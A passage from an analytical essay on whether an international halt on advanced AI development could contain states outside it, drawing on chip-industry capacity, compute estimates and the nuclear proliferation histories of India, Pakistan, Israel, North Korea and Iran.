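China has the most advanced chip industry of any country that might plausibly leave a halt, but it is far behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Huawei's processors are stuck at the 5-to-7-nanometer class because China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

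China is trying to build those machines itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype, which produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML, the only company that sells such machines, took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If China took just as long, it would finish in the early 2040s, well within a thirty-year halt.

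No other likely outsider has a comparable program. India's Tata group is building a factory in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner, but it will make chips at 28 nanometers and older, which the industry's leaders were making in 2011. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, and doubts that anyone will soon learn to make AI chips without enormous factories.

An outside state might not need the newest technology. Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, was a 28-nanometer design that did about 92 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, roughly a twentieth of what an H100 can do. If better methods had reduced the requirement to 340 H100-years, about 7,000 chips of that speed could complete the run in a year. The real number would be higher, because Google built this chip for running models, and training needs faster memory and better connections between chips.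 About ten countries already have factories at 28 nanometers or better, including Singapore, Israel and Ireland, but they still depend on foreign machines and materials, which the coalition could cut off.

### What a forecast made in 1990 would have missed

A large economy makes it easier to build a chip industry and to live with sanctions, so long-range economic forecasts give some idea of which states might be able to do both. A halt that began in 2027 would have lasted thirty years by 2057. In 2022 economists at Goldman Sachs projected that India's economy would reach about $22 trillion by 2050, after inflation, compared with $37 trillion for the United States and $42 trillion for China. Indonesia would be fourth, with a little over $6 trillion. By 2075 India would be slightly ahead of the United States, and Nigeria, Pakistan and Egypt would be among the seven largest economies.

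Such forecasts can be badly wrong. In 1990 China's economy was worth about $360 billion, or 6 percent of America's. It had grown more slowly than America's in dollar terms during the 1980s because the Chinese currency had lost much of its value. A forecast that extended both trends for thirty years would have put China's output at less than 5 percent of America's in 2020, when it was actually about 70 percent.

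A more careful forecaster would have used growth after inflation, which had been about 9 percent a year in China and 3 percent in the United States, and predicted that China's economy would reach about a third of America's size. China did keep growing at about 9 percent, but the forecast would still have underestimated its relative size by half, mostly because China's prices and currency also rose.

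Extending the dollar trends would also have put Japan's economy ahead of the United States' by 2020, when it was actually about a quarter as large. The Soviet Union, the other superpower of 1990, broke up the next year. Predicting which countries would matter for chips would have been just as hard, since TSMC was then only three years old.

If the projection is off by a factor of two, as the careful forecaster's was, India's economy in 2050 could be anywhere from $11 trillion to $44 trillion. That range runs from less than a third of projected American output to more than all of it.

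A lack of money is unlikely to stop a state from training a dangerous model. The $2.5 billion for 80,000 H100s is about 0.06 percent of India's yearly output and perhaps half a percent of the Emirates'. A state's size matters more if nobody will sell it chips and it has to make its own, though a small country with the right companies might manage that better than a large one without them.

### Which states might become capable

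If methods improved by only 10 percent a year, a dangerous model would still need 4,600 H100s running for a year at the end of the halt. Few states could keep that many chips working without the coalition's help. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany have important parts of the chip industry, and India might build one. All but India are American allies or partners that would probably join the coalition at the start, so they would become a danger mainly if they left. If methods improved this slowly, the supporters of chip controls would be largely right.

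At 20 percent a year, the requirement falls to 340 H100s, which would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices. The list might then grow to perhaps twenty states, including Britain, France, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Russia, Turkey, Brazil and Indonesia. Britain and France would have an advantage in skilled people, since Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral, the leading European developer of language models, is based in Paris.

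The Gulf states would probably be most capable in the first few years, while the chips they bought before the halt still worked, and less capable afterward unless they found a new supplier. India would probably become more capable over time. A count of capable states made at the start of the halt would therefore soon be out of date.

At 30 percent a year, 31 H100s would be enough, about twice the number anyone could own without inspection. Almost any government, many companies and some criminal groups could get that many, so a list of states would no longer be of much use.

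Outside states would also largely share the same rate of progress. If one of them published a better method, or if a spy or departing researcher took it elsewhere, all of them could use it. Barnett considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse and progress in methods almost impossible to reverse. The number of capable states might therefore stay small for twenty years and then jump. According to Ho, the advance from LSTMs to modern transformers reduced the compute needed more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, if the extrapolation is right. Another advance of that size would reduce a requirement of 80,000 chip-years to four.

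## India, Pakistan and Israel: three states that never joined the NPT

If only a few outside states could build dangerous AI in the first twenty years of a halt, the coalition would have time to deal with each of them separately. The members of the NPT had that chance with India, Pakistan and Israel, but all three built nuclear weapons. The United States, which did more than any other country to enforce the treaty, eventually accepted their arsenals.

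### How India got the bomb

In the early 1960s India had an advanced civilian nuclear program, and its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, campaigned for global disarmament. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear device in October 1964. When India and Pakistan went to war the next year, China openly sided with Pakistan.

India looked for a country that would promise to protect it. Battle's *India and Pakistan* uses declassified American documents to show why it never got a promise it trusted. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any commitment that might alienate Pakistan, an American ally. India did not want a formal alliance either, because it relied on Soviet aid and wanted to stay out of both Cold War blocs. By 1967 President Johnson supported some kind of guarantee, and American and Soviet officials discussed offering one to get India to sign the NPT. But India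 concluded that the nuclear powers might not keep such a promise in a crisis. This was another commitment problem, because a government could sincerely offer protection in 1967 and still back out later if keeping its word meant risking its own cities.

American officials also considered offering India joint scientific projects, so that it could gain prestige without a bomb, and publicizing how much an arsenal would cost. A paper written for the president in 1966 predicted that persuasion would probably achieve only a short delay. In May 1968, shortly before the NPT opened for signature, one of India's leading nuclear officials told American diplomats that signing would be political suicide for the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, and India never joined.

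India already had the means to make plutonium. Canada had provided a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States had supplied the heavy water that let it run on natural uranium. Some of the uranium in a reactor turns into plutonium, which India could extract at a plant nearby. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but the suppliers had asked for few checks. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a 1974 State Department cable, Schneider recalls that the United States warned India in 1970 that it would not accept any nuclear explosion as a peaceful use. India exploded a device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

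The test surprised the American government, although its analysts had warned in 1972 that India could probably hide the preparations. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) explains that President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, cared little about the NPT, so the intelligence agencies gave India's program a low priority. An official estimate in August 1972 put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even". A review after the explosion found that the evidence in the estimate had supported odds of 60–40 that India had decided to test. The coalition in an AI halt would also depend on intelligence agencies to watch outside states, and after ten quiet years the agencies might give that work a low priority too.

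India probably had motives besides security. In 1972, State Department analysts thought its strongest incentive might be the status of being a nuclear power, because it was still years away from being able to deter China. A bomb it could not deliver to Chinese cities would do little for its safety, but would be very popular at home.

The test mainly hurt India's civilian nuclear program. Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, and a 1978 American law ended nuclear cooperation with countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear sites. But the Soviet Union, which had tried to discourage the test, wanted to keep good relations with India, so it did not criticize India afterward and supplied much of what Canada had stopped sending.

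### The exporters' response

India's test exposed gaps in the NPT. The treaty required safeguards on exports of nuclear material and equipment, but it did not cover know-how, and it did little to discourage exporters from selling the plants that make bomb material. France, one of the main exporters, had not signed it. When Canada's foreign minister asked how to stop the technology from spreading, Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had no answer and admitted that American safeguards on India's heavy water had been "lousy".

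Kissinger then arranged secret talks among the exporters, which led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) names seven founders: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and West Germany. American officials considered France essential because Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without it. French diplomats feared that other countries would see the group as a cartel of nuclear haves. They agreed to take part after Kissinger promised the group would decide everything by consensus.

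In 1975 the seven agreed on a list of items they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and promised restraint in selling equipment to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The rules were voluntary. A senior American official thought they closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own. The group also could not agree on whether to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear sites, and it stopped meeting in 1978. It adopted that requirement only after the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much Iraq had bought. Today the group has 48 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

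France's role is encouraging for supporters of chip controls. It stayed outside the treaty but helped enforce export rules because it didn't want more nuclear-armed states either. A country with an important chip company might likewise refuse to sign an AI halt but agree not to sell to other outside states. Including France had a drawback, however, because the exporters decided by consensus and the limits could be no stricter than the least willing of them would accept.

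### Why the United States stopped punishing India

India did not test again for 24 years. On 11 and 13 May 1998 it exploded five devices, and Pakistan said it had exploded six by the end of the month. American law then required President Clinton to end most aid and all arms sales to both countries, stop government credit for trade with them, restrict American bank loans to their governments and oppose new loans from the World Bank.

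Congress began to ease these sanctions within two months to protect farm exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, and American farmers could not take part in its next auction, in mid-July, without government credit. The Senate voted 98–0 to exempt farm exports, and hardly anyone in the House debate mentioned nuclear weapons. That October, Congress let the president waive most of the other economic sanctions for a year. In October 1999, it made this power permanent and extended it to military sanctions.

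India had supporters in Washington. The number of Indian Americans had roughly tripled since 1980, to 1.2 million, and many were prosperous and gave money to both parties. By mid-1999 more than a quarter of the House belonged to a caucus that promoted good relations with India. American companies also wanted to sell to India's growing middle class.

President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on 22 September 2001. His administration had been preparing for weeks to lift India's, and the attacks of 11 September gave it a reason to include Pakistan. Wagner reports in *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan* that India's finance minister said the sanctions "had no meaning" for the economy, apart from some defense supplies. The minister had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but India's economy had kept growing under the sanctions.

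India still could not buy reactors or uranium from most countries. In July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to change that. India would separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones, open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors and continue its halt to nuclear testing. In return, the United States would sell it nuclear technology and persuade other exporters to do the same. India eventually put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. It did not have to join the NPT, give up any weapons or stop making plutonium for new ones.

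Nuclear exporters created the NSG because of India's first test in 1974. Exempting India from the group's main rule in 2008 required consensus, so any member could have blocked it. Several countries objected to the American draft at a meeting in Vienna on 4 September, according to Varadarajan (2008), but the group adopted a revised version two days later. In a statement, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a disarmament group, blamed "strong-arm pressure" by the United States on six governments. The final text took note of India's promise not to test but did not specify any consequences for breaking it (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008).

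By then it had become expensive to keep punishing India. Its economy had grown from about $420 billion in 1998 to about $1.2 trillion in 2008, so exporters who refused to sell to it were giving up far more business. Russia and France wanted to build reactors there, and American companies feared losing the contracts. Concern about China mattered even more than trade. In 2005 American officials said openly that they wanted to help India become a major world power, and many of them saw it as a counterweight to China. Punishment was also less useful than before, because India already had nuclear weapons and clearly would not give them up, so punishing it could only warn other countries.

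The NSG waiver weakened that warning. Pakistan asked for a similar deal and did not get one, but China agreed in 2010 to build two more power reactors there. Other NSG members thought this broke the group's rules, while China argued that an older contract covered the sale.

An AI halt could face the same pressure. If India became one of the world's three largest economies, as some forecasts suggest, and stayed outside the halt, a ban on trade with it would hurt the coalition's members more every year. The United States and China might also compete for closer ties with India while officially supporting the ban.

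### Pakistan's answer to India

Pakistan decided to build a bomb after losing a war to India in December 1971. The eastern half of the country became independent as Bangladesh, and in early 1972 Pakistan's new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told scientists to start work. Indian leaders heard about this, and the National Security Archive cites one scholar's suggestion that the news may have encouraged Indira Gandhi to test a nuclear device. India's test in 1974 then made Pakistan's program far more urgent.

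Pakistan tried to buy a plant from France that would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, but France gave up the sale under American pressure. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, offered another way. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind used in bombs. In 1975 he took designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan. His agents then bought parts from companies in Europe and elsewhere, often one component at a time so that no single order looked suspicious. Many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses and were not on the exporters' control lists.

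China helped too, and Battle calls it a leading provider of sensitive technology to Pakistan. By the mid-to-late 1980s Pakistan could probably have assembled a bomb.

The United States tried to stop Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, but its policy depended on events in Afghanistan. In 1979 it cut off most aid to Pakistan because of the enrichment program. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for sending weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in economic and military aid over six years. Two years later the State Department reported "unambiguous evidence" of a Pakistani weapons program, but the aid continued.

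In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this every year until 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify, and the aid stopped. The United States also withheld 28 F-16 fighter jets that Pakistan had bought, and years later agreed to pay $465 million in cash and goods as compensation.

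Rabinowitz's *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* argues that American governments made informal deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to ignore their weapons programs as long as those countries did not test. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) argues that the United States tried to stop all three programs and settled for limits on testing and assembling weapons when that failed. The two accounts are fairly compatible. Pakistan did not test until India did in 1998, so American pressure may have had some effect, but it did not stop Pakistan from getting the bomb.

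The 1998 sanctions hit Pakistan much harder than India. By 2001 Pakistan owed $32 billion abroad, and debt payments took 60 percent of the government's revenue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). Sanctions should work best on an economy this weak. After the September 2001 attacks, however, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan. Within two months it had lifted the nuclear sanctions, rescheduled part of the debt and waived a ban on aid to governments that had seized power in a coup. Although Pakistan was far poorer than India, it was too useful to the United States to punish during both wars in Afghanistan.

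### What Khan sold

Khan's buying network later began to sell nuclear technology. From the late 1980s it supplied Iran with centrifuge designs and parts. In the 1990s it provided centrifuge technology to North Korea, which was selling missiles to Pakistan at the time. Its largest known customer was Libya, which ordered equipment for thousands of centrifuges and received a bomb design. By then the network had companies or agents in Dubai, Malaysia, Switzerland, South Africa and Turkey.

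In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship stopped that was carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its program two months later, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Historians still disagree about how much Pakistan's government and army knew, although it is hard to see how large equipment could have left the country without some official help.

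A few years later an article in The New York Review of Books called Pakistan "arguably the worst proliferator on record" and noted that it was one of the largest recipients of American military aid. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so it had not broken the treaty by building weapons or selling the technology, but its customers had all joined and were violating it.

One state's bomb led to others over four decades. India wanted a bomb partly because China had one, Pakistan wanted one because of India, and Khan then helped three more countries. The calculation in which five outside states each had a 1 percent yearly chance of trying to build ASI assumed they would act independently. The nuclear record suggests that one state's attempt would make others more likely.

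AI would probably spread more easily than centrifuges did. Khan's network had to make thousands of precise parts and ship them across the world, which gave intelligence agencies many chances to notice. A state outside the halt could send a trained model or a better training method over the internet, and the buyer would need only enough chips to use it.

### Israel's undeclared weapons

Israel's leaders began working toward a bomb in the 1950s. Their country was small, its neighbors had tried to destroy it at its founding, and many of the leaders had lost relatives in the Holocaust. In 1957 France, then Israel's closest ally, secretly agreed to build a reactor near Dimona in the Negev desert, along with an underground plant to extract plutonium. Norway sold Israel heavy water on the promise that it was for peaceful use. Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, a year before the NPT opened for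 signature.

The United States discovered the Dimona site in 1960 and sent scientists to visit it during the next decade, but Israel controlled what they could see. After a visit in July 1969, the team reported that it had been unable to make a full examination, and members complained that their own government would not support a real inspection.

The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the new Nixon administration's debate over Israel's nuclear program. Israel wanted American F-4 Phantom jets, and some senior officials hoped to use the deliveries to pressure it to sign the NPT and not build a bomb. Nixon let them question Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, but refused to let them threaten to withhold the jets, which left them with nothing to bargain with.

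On 26 September 1969 Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, at the White House. No written record of the conversation is available, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test or declare a nuclear weapon. The White House then stopped pressing Israel. The following February Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the NPT, and the visits to Dimona ended. As late as 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did.

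Kissinger had explained the purpose of the arrangement earlier in 1969, writing that if Israel would not stop developing nuclear weapons, the United States might at least keep them from becoming "an established international fact" (quoted in Fox News' *newly released documents show nixon white house concerns about israeli nukes*). An open Israeli bomb would have put Arab governments under great pressure to build their own or to ask the Soviet Union for protection. While Israel kept quiet, they could avoid a public response. Nearly all Arab governments had signed the NPT by the spring of 1969, and none has built a nuclear weapon, although Iraq, Libya and probably Syria tried. Israel's silence also meant that later American presidents did not have to decide whether sanctions laws applied to a close ally.

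The Arab states knew about Israel's reactor at Dimona, and they resented a treaty that bound them while Israel stayed outside it. Egypt signed in 1968 but did not ratify until 1981. When the NPT's members met in 1995 to decide whether to make it permanent, Arab governments wanted action on Israel. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, and the Arab states then let the extension pass without a vote.

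Little came of the resolution. In 2010 the treaty's members agreed to hold a conference on the idea by 2012, but the United States announced that the conference would not take place as planned. The next review of the NPT, in 2015, ended without agreement because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a new deadline for the conference. Egypt still refuses to join the chemical weapons convention and cites Israel's nuclear arsenal as a reason. At the 2026 review, according to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), the United States opposed criticism of American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under safeguards. The treaty seems to many Arab diplomats to offer its members less protection than Israel has enjoyed outside it.

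Keeping silent about an outside state's AI program would make even less sense. Secrecy limited the political damage in Israel's case because other countries cannot easily copy or fear a bomb that nobody admits exists. But an undeclared ASI would be as dangerous as a declared one if its builder could not control it.

### Fifteen to 25 nuclear states, or nine

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States had almost 86 percent of these. India had about 190, Pakistan 170 and Israel 90, together less than 4 percent of the total.

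These arsenals are still dangerous. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict in decades, and India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. India's newer long-range missiles seem to be meant mainly to deter China, whose nuclear test led India to start its own nuclear program.

The spread of nuclear weapons slowed after 1964. Four states had followed the United States since 1945, or about one every five years. A rough projection at that rate gives about thirteen more by 2026, for a total of 18, which is within Kennedy's range. Only five more states built nuclear weapons: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

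The treaty may not be the reason for this. West Germany and Japan had American protection, many countries never wanted a bomb, and others found it too expensive. Kennedy was also describing a possibility, and politicians who want support for a treaty tend to stress the worst case.

### Did the NPT make the difference?

Political scientists have tried to separate the treaty's effect from these other causes. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's survey of 13 statistical studies. Six of the studies found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

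The NPT's effect is hard to measure, mainly because countries choose whether to join. Suppose that 90 countries have no interest in a bomb and sign because they give up nothing they want, while ten stay out to keep the option, and five of those build one. No member has a bomb and half the outsiders do, so the treaty looks very effective even though it changed nobody's behavior. The treaty can also look less effective than it is, because some governments that wanted a bomb, such as Iraq's, were members anyway and could use membership to get foreign help with civilian reactors.

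Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study. They used countries' records on other treaties to estimate how willing each was to accept such commitments in general, then compared NPT members with non-members that had seemed about equally willing to join. The members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty itself had an effect.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a country's record on other treaties may be a poor guide to whether its leaders secretly want a bomb. The few non-members left to compare with are also unusual. India and Pakistan have fought several wars with each other, and Israel has fought most of its neighbors. Statistical adjustment cannot show what Israel would have done if it had joined.

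Membership may reduce a country's need for a bomb, because inspections reassure it that its neighbors are not building one. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that joining can strengthen opponents of a bomb inside a country, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

### Sanctions that work before anyone sees them

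*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, argues that sanctions have deterred many states from starting nuclear weapons programs but have seldom stopped programs already under way. They did not stop India or Pakistan. Miller thinks the record of sanctions looks poor because their successes are hard to see.

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. Miller compared how likely each country was to pursue nuclear weapons before and after the United States made sanctions a serious threat in the late 1970s, and measured how much each depended on the United States. After the change in policy, dependent states became less likely to start programs. A credible threat should produce this pattern, because sanctions would hurt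 those states the most.

An example with invented numbers shows why successful threats are hard to see in the record. Suppose a government values a bomb at 10, and sanctions would cost it 30 if it depended on the United States and 5 if it did not. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance of sanctions, the expected cost is 6 for a dependent state and 1 for an independent one, so both start building one. If a new law raises the chance to 80 percent, the expected costs become 24 and 4. The dependent state then never starts, so it is never sanctioned. The independent state starts anyway and continues after it is sanctioned, because the sanctions cost it only 5. Anyone who counted only the sanctions that were imposed would conclude that sanctions never work.

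A dependent state might also start a weapons program because it wrongly thinks the chance of sanctions is still 20 percent. When it learns that sanctions are coming, it stands to lose 30 over something worth 10, so it stops. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, concludes that sanctions can stop an existing program in these circumstances. Taiwan and South Korea, which relied on the United States for defense as well as trade, each began work on a bomb and gave it up under American pressure.

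Miller's evidence has a selection problem too. Dependent states often had American protection, which gave them less reason to want a bomb. Comparing the same kinds of states before and after the 1970s helps, but there were other changes in those years, including the growth of the NPT and the suppliers' group. The case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan make the argument more convincing because they trace how governments reacted to particular threats.

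The promise to lift sanctions also has to be believable. In a later report, Miller (2019) recommends that governments give prompt and meaningful relief to a state that agrees to stop, even if they have other disputes with it. Otherwise the state has little to gain by agreeing.

### What each side takes from the record

People who think a coalition could contain outside states can point out that very few of the countries able to build a bomb did so. If Miller is right, an AI coalition should threaten severe penalties before any outside state starts a dangerous project. Most middle powers depend on the United States, China or both, so the threat would be serious. The coalition would also have export controls from the start. The nuclear exporters wrote theirs only after India exploded a bomb, and took almost two more decades to require inspections at all of a buyer's sites.

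Pessimists can reply that India, Pakistan and Israel had the strongest motives to build nuclear weapons, and that all three succeeded. Each got crucial help from a foreign government or companies, and each had a powerful backer when it needed one. The Soviet Union supplied India after Canada stopped, China helped Pakistan, and the United States protected Israel. Similar relationships could weaken the duty Scher and colleagues propose for members not to obstruct action against outside states.

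India offers mixed support for those who stress fair terms, since it wanted safety from China as well as equal treatment. It finally accepted a deal that gave it trade and recognition in return for inspections of its civilian sites. Other governments could offer those terms because they had decided they could tolerate an Indian bomb. A coalition could offer a rising state chips, money or a vote to stay out of the race for ASI, but it could not let the state keep an ASI program in return for opening its other data centers to inspectors.

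The United States and China would have to hold that position even when the outside state was a friend. Under the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, no country has a veto, so a majority of the council could overrule them. But MIRI's later draft gives each of the two a veto, so China could block collective penalties against Pakistan, and the United States could block them against Israel. Other members could still act on their own, but few would want to sanction a country that either superpower was protecting.

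## North Korea's exit from the NPT and Iran's threat to follow

India, Pakistan and Israel never promised to go without nuclear weapons, so they broke no promise by building them. A state that joins the NPT and later leaves causes a different problem. As a member it can build reactors, train engineers and buy equipment that exporters might refuse to sell an outsider, and it can keep all of this after it withdraws. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal. Since September 2026, some members of Iran's parliament have been trying to get Iran to withdraw too.

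### What Article X requires

Article X of the NPT gives every member the right to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were. No one else has to agree that the events are serious enough.

Article X, the NPT's withdrawal clause, has no rule about the reactors and materials a state acquired as a member. A member's main safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as its membership, so IAEA inspectors lose their right of access when it leaves. The state can then use the same plants to make bombs without breaking the NPT.

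### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, mainly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for selling it power reactors, which never arrived. By then it was finishing its own small reactor at Yongbyon, north of the capital. The reactor followed a declassified British design from the 1950s and ran on natural uranium, which North Korea mines.

New members have 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. North Korea took more than six years, and objected to the American nuclear weapons in South Korea until President George H. W. Bush withdrew them in 1991. In May 1992 it told the IAEA that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion in 1990, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

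Inspectors could check when North Korea had extracted its plutonium because one form of plutonium decays at a known rate into the element americium. Extraction removes any americium already there, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the extraction took place. The samples from Yongbyon pointed to several rounds of extraction between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, and American intelligence thought it might have enough for one or two bombs.

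In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste from the extra extractions. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's alleged bias as the extraordinary events behind its decision. The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, questioned whether these counted, but they had no power to reject the notice. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

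The dispute over inspections continued, and in spring 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it had already made. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon, but former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped restart negotiations. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor, the extraction plant and two larger reactors it was still building. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material and supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was running.

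The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, though neither side was happy with the deal. Oil shipments were often late, and the consortium didn't pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, although the target for finishing them was 2003. North Korea had been buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network. In October 2002 American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment program. They said North Korea admitted this, which it later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors.

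On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. Many governments rejected this reasoning, but the treaty's members have never formally decided whether North Korea has left. The usual count of 191 members still includes it.

That year North Korea said it had extracted the plutonium from the 8,000 rods, probably enough for about five bombs. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006 and five more by 2017. In 2025 SIPRI estimated that it had about 50 warheads.

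### Why a poor and isolated state succeeded

Export controls could do little to stop North Korea from building the Yongbyon reactor because it had a British design, uranium and enough trained people. Centrifuges were harder to build, and North Korea needed foreign suppliers for them. For an AI halt, the equivalent of the reactor design is the published research and open-weight models that any state can already download. A poor state would still need chips, but if training methods improved by 30 percent a year, it might eventually need very few.

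North Korea also had a lot of time before the Security Council punished it. The IAEA reported it to the Council in February 2003, and the Council met in April without taking action. The Council imposed its first sanctions five days after the 2006 nuclear test, 45 months after North Korea announced its withdrawal. In the earlier repeated game, a government facing a weak coalition holds back only if its weight on the future is at least 0.8. If the government values each year at 90 percent of the year before, a 45-month delay reduces its weight to 0.9^3.75, or about 0.67. North Korea's leaders may have cared more about the future than that, but they had good reason to think punishment would be slow. In January 2003 the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and any attack on North Korea would have risked artillery fire on Seoul.

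The other reason was that outsiders had little left to take away. A famine in the 1990s had killed hundreds of thousands of people without bringing down the government, and North Korea hardly traded with the United States. It depended on China for food and fuel, but China feared its neighbor's collapse more than a North Korean bomb. This fits Miller's finding that American sanctions mostly deter countries that depend on the United States.

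The Security Council eventually imposed severe sanctions. By the end of 2017 it had banned most of North Korea's main exports and capped its oil imports. North Korea kept its weapons even though its exports fell, by South Korean estimates, from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018.

The Agreed Framework probably limited the arsenal more than the sanctions did. North Korea never finished its two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Supporters of chip controls could take some comfort from this, since a deal that fails after eight years can still permanently damage a weapons program. But a coalition that needed a halt to last thirty years would have to make several such deals in a row, with a state that had learned it could win concessions by threatening to leave.

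### How Russia came to protect North Korea

Russia voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it needed ammunition, which North Korea had in large quantities. That May, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal for tighter sanctions. North Korea began sending shells and missiles to Russia in 2023, and in late 2024 it sent troops.

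A panel of eight UN experts had monitored the sanctions since 2009 and published regular reports on who was breaking them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. Russia argued that the sanctions should have an end date, but the panel had been investigating North Korean arms sales to Russia. The panel stopped work at the end of April. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, which has no UN authority.

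The sanctions are still in force and legally bind Russia. They limit North Korea to 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, used satellite images of tankers to estimate that Russia supplied more than a million barrels between March and November 2024.

This happened about two decades after North Korea left the NPT, and it had little to do with the country's size or economy. A great power needed something North Korea could sell. The same could happen during a halt, when an outside state would only need to become useful to one of the two countries with a veto.

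### Iran's debate about leaving

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and built its enrichment plants as a member, although it hid parts of the program for years. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and again in the war that began in February 2026.

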